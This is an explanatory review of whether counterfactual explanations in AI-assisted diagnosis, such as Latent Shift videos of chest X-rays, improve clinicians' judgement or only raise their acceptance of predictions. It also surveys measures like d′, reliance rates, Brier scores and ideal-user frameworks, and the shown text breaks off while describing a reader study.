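# Whether counterfactual explanations inform clinicians or only persuade them in AI-assisted diagnosis

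## What a counterfactual explanation shows, and how it could inform or persuade

In AI-assisted diagnosis, a clinician reads a medical image alongside a computer model's output. Suppose the image is a chest X-ray and the model reports a mass, a solid lesion in the lung that may be a tumour. Next to the report, a short looping video of the same X-ray shows the suspected mass shrinking until the model would no longer report it. The clinician watches the video, looks back at the original, and either accepts or overrules the finding.

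The last frame of that video is a counterfactual explanation: an altered version of the input, changed so that the AI system would give a different output. Counterfactuals are one kind of contrastive explanation, which sets out why a system gave this output rather than a named alternative (here, "mass" rather than "no mass"). The most common display in medical imaging is instead the saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, object that such a map gives only a location, so two diseases that affect the same part of the lung can produce nearly identical maps. In their example, a model reports pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and the counterfactual shows the curved upper edge of the fluid disappearing, so the viewer learns which feature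 mattered as well as where it is.

Watching the video may help the clinician tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, which is the information effect. It may also make the clinician more willing to accept predictions whether they are right or wrong, which is the persuasion effect. One video can have both effects at once, and a clinician's increased confidence after watching it could come from either.

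Whether a counterfactual can inform depends partly on three properties that are easily confused. An explanation is valid if the altered image changes the model's output, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on that image. It is faithful if it correctly shows what the model used to reach its output. It is plausible if it looks right to the person reading it, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that some researchers call plausibility "persuasiveness". One of them is Herman (2017), who proposed separating descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*.

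A counterfactual can have some of these properties and lack others. Changing pixels too faintly for anyone to see can flip a classifier's output, which produces a valid counterfactual that gives the clinician no information. Some researchers have also used image-translation networks to turn abnormal X-rays into normal-looking ones, but Singla and colleagues point out that these networks work independently of the classifier. The resulting image may be an excellent picture of healthy lungs, but nothing in how it was made links it to how the classifier reached its output.

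### How Latent Shift makes the video

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe one of the simplest ways to produce such a video, using a mass on a chest X-ray as one example. Their method, Latent Shift, needs two neural networks, which developers can train separately. The first is a classifier *f*, which takes an image *x* and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. The team calibrated it so that 0.5 is the threshold for reporting. The second is an autoencoder, which has an encoder *E* and a decoder *D*. Their encoder compresses an image of about 50,000 pixels into a list of 4,608 numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds an image from that list.

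The procedure starts by encoding the X-ray:

$$z = E(x)$$

It then computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to *z*. For each number in the list, the gradient gives the rate at which the score for "mass" would rise if that number increased slightly. The next step moves *z* along this gradient by an amount λ, and the decoder turns the result back into an image:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

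A positive λ exaggerates the features that raise the score, and a negative λ removes them. At λ = 0, the output is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original. Varying λ over a range of values produces the frames of the video. Because the gradient is computed only at the starting point, all the frames lie on one straight line through the latent space.

The method uses an autoencoder because the decoder can only produce images resembling the X-rays in its training data, so the change is one that a person can see. Following the gradient of the raw pixels would amount to an adversarial attack, a scatter of imperceptible changes that happens to flip the output.

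Cohen and colleagues chose the range of λ so that the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other, because the findings seemed clearest to them when the video removed the disease. This range may not take the score across the threshold. If a reconstruction scores 0.9, its score falls to about 0.6, and the model would still report a mass. The pseudocode in their appendix allows a larger drop of 0.5 but also stops if the score starts to rise again, so neither version guarantees that the prediction will change. By the strict definition, some of these videos are therefore not valid counterfactuals, but a clinician watching the mass fade could not tell.

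There is some evidence that the method responds to the classifier it explains. The team reduced each video to a still map showing each pixel's largest change across the frames. They then replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the map. If a map reflects the classifier, it should quickly stop resembling the original. The Latent Shift map lost its resemblance fastest of the methods compared, while the map from guided backpropagation, an established saliency technique, barely changed even with much of the network randomised. A faithful map must pass this check, but passing falls well short of proving faithfulness, since a map can depend on the classifier and still misrepresent the basis for its predictions.

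### What the decoder leaves out

A video can show only what the decoder can reproduce. Cohen and colleagues found that a large latent representation gave spotty changes with no clear relation to the disease. With a smaller one, the heart visibly grew and shrank, as it should for a model that detects enlarged hearts. With an even smaller one, the ribs disappeared. The researchers chose the size to suit the findings they were studying, partly by looking at the results, even though larger sizes gave maps that overlapped better with experts' outlines. They had reasonable doubts about overlap as a measure, but their choice meant that plausibility influenced the design before any clinician saw a video.

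A more awkward problem is that reconstructing an X-ray lowers the classifier's score on average, even before λ changes. Cohen and colleagues ran their classifiers on original X-rays and on their plain reconstructions, using 500 images for each combination of classifier and finding. The average score dropped by 0.12 for images with the finding and by 0.04 for images without it. For the classifier they later showed to radiologists, the average "mass" score on X-rays with a mass fell from 0.61 to 0.49, just under the reporting threshold. The largest drop was in another classifier's score for effusion, which fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

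So the video explains a slightly different image from the one the model scored. The team thinks reconstruction removes some features that raise the score. Any features lost this way cannot appear in the video, and they may be the ones that pushed the original prediction over the threshold.

Newer methods produce sharper images using generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In the version by Singla and colleagues, the user chooses the score the classifier should return, and the generator produces a matching X-ray. The generator must be retrained for every new classifier, which *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists among the drawbacks of the approach. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm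 to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) partly cover a retinal photograph with noise and then remove the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pulls the image towards the target diagnosis, while a penalty on distance keeps it close to the original.

Both approaches still depend on the generator. GANs paired with an encoder can drop small or unusual details, so Singla and colleagues added a segmentation network and an object detector to preserve pacemakers and other devices in the image. An ordinary classifier's gradients tend to produce changes too slight to see, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined them with gradients from a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The resulting image reflects both classifiers, although only one made the prediction.

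Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make this objection more generally in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that existing methods use one black box to explain another, which makes it hard to tell whether a given change reflects the classifier's decision boundary or is an artefact of the generator. Their method, which uses no generator, finds a diseased image close to the patient's, identifies the pixels that suffice for the classifier to label it diseased, and moves a small patch of the patient's image towards those pixel values until the classification changes. They deliberately give up clinical realism because they think an audit should expose a model that classifies a meaningless smudge as a tumour. A clinician making a diagnosis may find the smudge harder to use than a developer would.

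### What a clinician could learn

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that each measured one or more of the same few kinds of understanding. In the X-ray case, a clinician could learn about the patient (whether there is a mass), this prediction (whether the model is wrong here), or the model (which features make it report a mass). If *t(x)* is the true answer for an image and *m(x)* is the model's answer, the model is wrong when *t(x)* ≠ *m(x)*. When there are only two possible answers, a clinician who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the true answer.

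Their main result is that, without assumptions about what the reader knows of the task, an explanation can improve only the reader's understanding of the model. The explanation is computed from the model, so it carries information about *m* but none about *t* beyond what the prediction already gave. Any further information about *t* has to come from the reader. A layperson could learn from the video that the model reacts to a pale round patch and still not know whether pale round patches are tumours.

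A radiologist is better placed to interpret a counterfactual explanation. Cohen and colleagues ran a small reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. One of their two radiologists became sure that the model sometimes reported pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) "just because there is a chest tube". Doctors insert such a tube to drain the air, and it may still be there after the air has gone. The radiologist knew this, and so could treat an observation about the model's features as a reason to doubt particular predictions. If the image generator had erased tubes, the radiologist would not have had this evidence.

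Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with people, which they describe as support for the theory rather than a direct test of it. Participants agreed with the model more often when the set-up gave them no intuitions to draw on, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The second result is desirable if the explanation is faithful, because a model that uses the right features deserves more trust. If the explanation is merely plausible, the same tendency leads people to agree with the model without good reason.

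The video might also help the clinician learn about the patient more directly, by drawing attention to a patch behind the heart that the clinician had overlooked. A second look at the original X-ray could then settle the matter. This is a benefit, but a hand-drawn circle round the patch might help as much, and the clinician could benefit without learning anything about the model.

False positives are the hard case for counterfactual explanations. Latent Shift removes whatever raised the score, so something will fade from the image whether the model found a tumour or misread the place where a rib crosses a blood vessel. The explanation can help a clinician tell the two apart only through what fades and where. But a decoder that has learned what masses look like may make the crossing look rather like a mass as it fades.

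### How the picture itself can persuade

Research on displays in other fields gives reason to take that danger seriously. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of work on trust in machines, much of it from aviation and process control, and found that trust often follows surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In one experiment on target detection, more realistic imagery raised trust and reliance on the machine's cues. In another, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

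Medical counterfactuals have since become very realistic. In a test, ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not tell Ilanchezian and colleagues' generated retinal photographs from real ones, although experts could still identify generated cross-sectional scans of the retina at better than chance. Clinicians need some realism because they cannot interpret a blurred or anatomically impossible image. But image quality depends on the generator, so a good generator can produce realistic images even when the classifier is poor.

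Motion probably adds to the effect, though this is an inference. A mass that appears and disappears as the score rises and falls looks like a demonstration of cause and effect. It does demonstrate that changing the patch changes the model's score, but the viewer can easily go from there to believing that the patch is a mass.

Any moving or highlighted patch also draws the eye, just as strongly where there is no abnormality. A clinician who focuses on that spot may start to find an ambiguous shadow there suspicious, and may examine the rest of the lung less closely.

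A counterfactual may also persuade by showing a vivid picture of disease. Some counterfactuals change a healthy image into a diseased one. Ilanchezian and colleagues, for example, add lesions to retinal images from people who have none. Even a video that mainly removes a mass may exaggerate it for a few frames. Lee and See cite work showing that people assess a risk differently when it is conveyed through vivid images and specific instances than when it is stated as a percentage. A clinician who has just seen a generated image of what this patient's tumour would look like may find it hard to set aside.

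Appearance can still be a useful signal. Lee and See describe a detection task in which the brightness of each source indicated its reliability, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. A visual feature can inform if it differs between right and wrong predictions, but if it is the same for both, it can only raise or lower acceptance of all predictions. Some experiments therefore include a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

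### What appropriate trust means

Lee and See advised designers to design for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, which depends on trust but also on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A tired radiologist may follow a model without trusting it much. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

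They also distinguish calibration, how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do, from resolution, how precisely that trust separates different levels of capability. If a model is right on 80% of X-rays, a radiologist who puts 80% confidence in every prediction is well calibrated overall, but this trust doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong. An explanation of a single prediction is useful mostly for improving resolution.

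Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) add, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that warranted trust must result from the model's actual trustworthiness, so that making the model worse would in principle lower the trust. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and good models, but making the model worse would not change the interface or this user's trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

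They use the definition to propose a test in which researchers measure users' trust, degrade the model, and measure trust again. For the X-ray video, the test would show whether clinicians trust a degraded classifier less when the same decoder animates its predictions. On this account, an explanation can produce warranted trust when the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of how such a decision should be made. A plausible but unfaithful video seems to meet the second requirement but not the first, and a clinician cannot tell this by watching it.

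Appropriate trust is high where the AI prediction is right and low where it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is similarly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and not otherwise. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls this definition of reliance incoherent. One difficulty is that the clinician has to decide before anyone knows the answer. If everything on the screen and in the X-ray points to a mass, accepting the finding is a sound decision even if the biopsy later comes back clear. Lee and See similarly allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. The definition therefore works poorly for judging a single decision, and better as a standard for many decisions taken together. By that standard, a clinician who has learned something from the explanations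 should accept right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference should be larger than it would be without the explanations.

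## Measures that separate better judgement from greater acceptance

Researchers often report simpler measures, such as average confidence or average accuracy, instead of the gap between how often clinicians accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones. Both averages can rise while the gap stays the same.

### Why averages mislead

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked alone at first, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant rise. Their average error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days, but with so few people this difference could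 easily be chance. The explanation may have helped them see when the model was close, or it may only have reassured them. The averages don't show which, because they combine the images on which the model did well with those on which it did badly.

Average trust ratings have the same defect, and they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

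Accuracy is closer to what matters for patients, but it can rise without any improvement in judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens when a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the person accepts a share *A* of its recommendations, the expected accuracy on a yes-or-no task is

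$$\text{accuracy} = A\,p + (1 - A)(1 - p)$$

If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts its recommendations at random gets 50% of decisions right when they accept half of them and 66% right when they accept 90%, even though they are no better at telling which recommendations are correct.

They also imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, and all of those are right. With the other, they accept 90%, and every recommendation they reject is right. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

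### Signal detection applied to AI advice

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have already used it to study how people spot AI errors. In this use, the signal is a right prediction. A reference standard such as a biopsy settles whether each AI prediction is right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or rejects it. Let *H* be the share of right predictions that the clinician accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

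$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

These formulas come from a simple model in which each prediction looks more or less credible to the clinician, who accepts it if its credibility passes some threshold. Right predictions look more credible on average than wrong ones, and the clinician's discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The acceptance bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold. At *c* = 0 the clinician accepts wrong predictions as often as they reject right ones, and a lower *c* means they accept predictions more readily.

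The table below shows how a hypothetical radiologist reads the same kind of cases with no explanation, with an explanation that only persuades, and with an explanation that informs.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Correct decisions if the AI is right in 80% of cases | Correct decisions if the AI is right in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 76.0% | 70.0% |
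| Persuading explanation | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 80.6% | 66.5% |
| Informing explanation | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.76 | −0.30 | 84.8% | 80.0% |

The first accuracy figure is 76% because, of 100 predictions, the radiologist accepts 64 of the 80 that are right and rejects 12 of the 20 that are wrong. The persuading explanation barely changes d′ but lowers *c*, so the radiologist accepts more predictions of both kinds. When 80 of 100 predictions are right, the radiologist accepts more additional right predictions than wrong ones, and accuracy rises by almost five percentage points. When only 50 are right, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. The informing explanation raises accuracy in both settings.

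Persuasion can therefore look like a benefit when the AI is usually right. In this example, persuasion breaks even when the AI is right about 63% of the time, and a model fit for clinical use should do better. In the first setting, a radiologist who accepted every prediction without looking at the X-ray would score 80%, and the persuaded radiologist does barely better.

The gain in accuracy is still real, and some clinicians may need persuading. If the AI is right in 80% of cases and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.10 would do best with *c* at about −1.26, which gives 82% correct. At −0.29, this radiologist rejects too much good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring the AI was a more common failure than following it too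 readily. But the benefit depends on the model staying accurate. If the model gets worse after a change of scanner or patients, the persuaded radiologist will go on accepting its predictions and will be no better than before at noticing which are wrong.

The same pattern appears in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI advice based on several kinds of data, and some also saw explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But participants with explanations overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% of the time, against 40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns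 against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

It does not rule out such help either. The relevant statistic is the interaction between having an explanation and the advice being right, which measures roughly the same thing as a change in d′. The estimate was 0.143 with a standard error of 0.165, so the true value could be zero or a moderate improvement. A trial would need many more decisions to detect a change in discrimination than to detect a change in accuracy.

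### Where d′ and c can fail

The formulas assume that right and wrong predictions vary equally in how credible they look. AI errors may well vary more, since some are glaring and others subtle. If the spread for wrong predictions were one and a half times that for right ones, and the invented radiologist lowered the threshold until *H* reached 0.90, *F* would rise to about 0.52 and d′ would go from 1.10 to 1.24 without any gain in information. To guard against this, researchers can ask clinicians to rate each prediction on a scale, such as six points from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right", and plot *H* against *F* at each possible threshold. An explanation that only persuades moves clinicians to another point on the same curve, without raising the curve as added information would.

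Pooling clinicians causes a different distortion. If two radiologists both have a d′ of 1.10, but one has a *c* of −1 and the other a *c* of 1, averaging their acceptance rates before applying the formula gives a d′ of only 0.68. An explanation that made them equally willing to accept predictions would raise the pooled d′, even if neither became better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Clinicians do differ this much. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, when participants saw the model's estimates without explanations, agreement with the model ranged from 29% for one participant to 100% for two others. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ for each clinician, or fit a statistical model with a separate threshold for each. They also need to correct rates of 100% before calculating d′, because *z*(1) is infinite.

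A high d′ also doesn't show that the clinician used the AI. A radiologist who never looks at the AI's output might diagnose 85% of X-rays correctly, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this radiologist's answers would match 85% of the AI's right predictions and 15% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of about 2.07. Studies should therefore report the difference in d′ with and without the explanation, on comparable cases with the same predictions. This difference may come from clinicians looking more closely at the patient's X-ray rather than understanding the model better, but it still counts as an information effect.

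The wording of the question affects which skill the answers reflect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on lay people checking factual claims. In a pilot, they asked whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. They then asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and added a time limit. The new question directed attention to the AI, but choosing to do more research doesn't mean a participant judged the prediction wrong. Similarly, a radiologist who orders a CT scan after an uncertain X-ray finding has neither accepted nor rejected the finding, and researchers must decide in advance how to count that response.

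Finally, *H* and *F* combine errors with very different consequences. Accepting a false report of a mass may lead to an unnecessary scan, while accepting a false all-clear may delay treatment for cancer. Researchers can calculate d′ and *c* separately for positive and negative predictions, though each estimate then uses fewer cases. Separate estimates are especially useful for counterfactuals because a video that removes a suspected mass and one that adds a mass to a clear lung may not be equally persuasive.

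### Reliance after an unaided first answer

When a clinician accepts a right prediction, the AI may have changed the clinician's mind or may only have confirmed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by asking for an answer before showing the advice and for a second answer afterwards. They then count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

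$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of initial errors that a person corrects by adopting correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct initial answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice. Calculating either measure requires the person's unaided answer, because it determines which cases go into the denominator. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish a radiologist who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

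An explanation that informs should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. Persuasion raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern close to persuasion for explanations that included examples. Relative AI reliance was higher with them than with explanations that showed only feature importance, and relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0 to 24.6% for the decrease), so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

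Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but this change was not significant. The researchers concluded that participants had not simply accepted more advice, because that would have lowered self-reliance significantly.

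This conclusion is too strong. Self-reliance fell slightly, and the lack of statistical significance is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%. They seldom changed their minds and barely distinguished right advice from wrong, which undermines Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of high self-reliance without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so the gap grew by about seven points. If the four rates are treated as independent, that change has a standard error of about six points, so it is only weak evidence of an information effect.

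The two measures also leave out every case in which the clinician's first answer matched the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because no one can observe reliance in them, but they include some of the most interesting ones for counterfactual explanations. Neither measure would count a radiologist who made the same error as the model, mistaking the crossing of a rib and a blood vessel for a mass, and then realised from the video what had caused it. They would also miss a radiologist whose correct first diagnosis matched the model's, but who abandoned it because the explanation looked odd.

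Restricting the count can also leave very little data. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 physicians, reports higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance when citations seemed to support the AI's answer. Only 48 of the 736 decisions counted towards self-reliance. Which cases count also depends on skill. Experts make fewer initial errors than trainees, and those errors probably involve harder images, so the two groups' relative AI reliance is measured on different cases.

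Asking clinicians for a first answer may itself change their second. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can become anchored to their initial guess, and that in many real settings they see the AI's advice from the start. A radiologist who has just typed "no mass" may defend that answer against the video more stubbornly than one who had not yet committed. Asking for two answers fits a hospital where the AI acts as a second reader after the radiologist's report. Where the AI's output appears with the image, comparing separate groups with and without explanations is closer to practice, but it cannot show which individual decisions the AI changed.

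Neither a clinician nor a model is likely to estimate a measurement exactly, so Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was closer than the clinician's, or did not rely on it when its estimate was further off. Appropriate reliance went from 65.8% without explanations to 69.2% with them, which was not a significant change. The model's average error was 9.4 days, against 23.5 for unaided clinicians, so accepting its estimates more often would probably have raised appropriate reliance even if clinicians had not become better at judging when to rely on it.

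### Scoring stated confidence

Clinicians often hold a prediction to be likely without being sure of it, and accept-or-reject decisions lose that detail. Researchers can recover it by asking for a probability. If *q* is the stated probability that an AI prediction is right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the Brier score over *n* predictions is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

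A lower score is better. The rule is proper, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a prediction has a 70% chance of being right gains nothing on average by claiming 90% to seem decisive, or 50% to seem cautious.

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and a clinician gives every prediction a probability of 80%, for a Brier score of 0.16. If an explanation persuades the clinician to raise every probability to 95%, the score worsens to about 0.18. An explanation that informs the clinician might let them identify a fifth of the predictions as doubtful and give those 40% and the rest 90%. If the AI is right at those rates in the two groups, the score improves to 0.12. The clinician's average confidence is still 80%, so a study that reported only the average would show no effect.

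In Lee and See's terms, the persuaded clinician has lost calibration and the informed one has gained resolution. The Brier score, where lower is better, combines both properties, so it can improve through persuasion alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A clinician who is 60% confident in every prediction scores 0.20, and an explanation that raises that confidence to 80% across the board improves the score to 0.16 without helping the clinician identify any errors. Researchers therefore need to report calibration and resolution separately, because resolution is the part that reflects information.

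Few studies of explanations in medicine could calculate these measures from a typical questionnaire. Five-point and seven-point scales don't translate into probabilities, because one clinician's "confident" may mean 70% and another's 95%. Clinicians may also need practice at stating probabilities before their estimates are useful.

Better probability estimates may not lead to better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and forgoing it is worth a fixed ε between 0 and 1, so the physician should order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε. With ε at 0.5, raising a correct suspicion from 60% to 90% improves the Brier score but changes nothing for the patient. Guo and colleagues derive a scoring rule for this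 decision that gives credit only for being on the right side of ε. Where the values are disputed, they propose checking the result across a range of proper scoring rules.

### Comparing clinicians with an ideal user

None of these measures shows how well anyone could have done with the information available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal user who has the same information. For each case, this user sees the features of the case, the person's unaided answer and the AI's recommendation, knows how these relate to the truth, and picks the person's answer or the AI's, whichever has the higher expected payoff.

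Their framework needs four quantities. *R* is the ideal user's average payoff, and *R*₀ is the payoff from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. *B* is what the person actually achieved with the AI's help. Then comes a second ideal user, who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did, but may choose which ones. Calling this user's payoff *R*ₘ, the framework divides the shortfall into two parts:

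$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

In another invented example, a radiologist and the AI disagree on 100 X-rays. In 50 of them, an ideal user could tell from the image that the AI has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 50, its chance is 30%. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers. The ideal user follows it only in the first group and gets 80. The radiologist follows it in 45 cases from the first group and 25 from the second, and gets 66. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 70 times would get 72. Of the 20 correct answers that the ideal user gains over always following the AI, the radiologist misses 8 by following it too often (a reliance loss of 0.4) and 6 by choosing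 the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 0.3). An explanation that informs should reduce the discrimination loss. One that persuades would increase this radiologist's reliance loss, but would reduce it for someone who follows the AI too rarely.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three published experiments, none of them medical. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising people to trust the AI less would not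 have addressed the main problem.

Another reanalysis shows that a study's design can hide whether explanations improve judgement. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user gained very little from combining their answers with the AI's. No explanation could therefore have made the combined performance much better than the AI's alone. The third experiment concerned the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. People did better when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no answers, and no fixed rule linked their probabilities to their decisions. A trial of explanations in diagnosis would therefore need to record both clinicians' probabilities and their decisions.

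Oddly, an explanation has no value for the ideal user. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves this for any explanation computed from the input and the prediction. The ideal user already has both and knows how they relate to the truth, so a summary of them cannot add anything:

$$R(\text{image, prediction, explanation}) = R(\text{image, prediction})$$

If the user has all of the model's input, even the prediction is redundant. A counterfactual can then help only by overcoming a human limitation, such as a radiologist's inability to examine every part of an image equally well or to know what the classifier learned from its training data.

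The paper therefore separates three values. The theoretic value is the most that an ideal user could gain from the case information, compared with knowing only how common the disease is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the effect of showing people the explanation, which only an experiment can measure. In a demonstration with hospital records and chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline payoff, so the task left some room for explanations to help.

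In the same demonstration, Guo and colleagues estimated how much four kinds of explanation reveal about the disease when the ideal user sees nothing else. Similar real cases, including the nearest case with a different predicted label, revealed more than either of the two methods that score each feature's influence. They call that nearest case a counterfactual example, but it is another patient's record, so the result does not transfer to altered images of the same patient. They add that the ranking may not match how useful the explanations are to people.

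Behavioural value has the weakness of any average payoff. In the table above, the persuading explanation has a positive behavioural value when the AI is right in 80% of cases and a negative one when it is right in 50%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure instead how much a source of information could add to the decisions people already make:

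$$\text{complementary value of } V = R(\text{decisions}, V) - R(\text{decisions})$$

A small value means either that *V* carries little information about the truth or that people have already used that information. The team built an explanation that highlights which features contribute information people have not used. In an online experiment, adding it to a standard display of feature importance reduced people's errors more than the standard display alone did. The drop in average error does not show whether people also became better at recognising wrong predictions.

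The ideal user's performance is hard to estimate for medical images. Every X-ray is different, so a method that treats each one as a distinct signal will learn the right answer for each and make the ideal user look infallible. Real clinicians then appear to have a large discrimination loss even if no one could have done better. The 2024 reanalyses relied on an upper bound of this kind, although Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative method, which groups similar cases and checks the result on held-out data. Grouping X-rays discards details that a radiologist may use, so it may set the standard too low. A radiologist may also know things that are not in the data, such as the patient's history or a colleague's remark, and could then outperform the ideal user.

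## Studies that ask people what they think of the explanation

To calculate d′ or any of the reliance measures, researchers need clinicians to act on predictions that are sometimes wrong. Developers of new counterfactual methods often run a simpler study, in which they show examples to doctors or volunteers and ask whether the images look real and make sense, and whether the AI now seems trustworthy.

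### Twelve residents and six X-rays

In 2023, Singla and colleagues tested their videos on 12 radiology residents, qualified doctors with at least a year of training in the specialty. Each resident saw six chest X-rays that a classifier had scored for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The team chose two X-rays with high scores, two with low scores and two with scores near the middle.

For each X-ray, the resident gave a diagnosis, saw the classifier's decision and said whether they agreed with it. They then rated the decision under four conditions, always first on its own and then, in random order, with a saliency map, the team's counterfactual video and a video from a CycleGAN. The CycleGAN is an image-translation network that works independently of the classifier. The residents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the averages.

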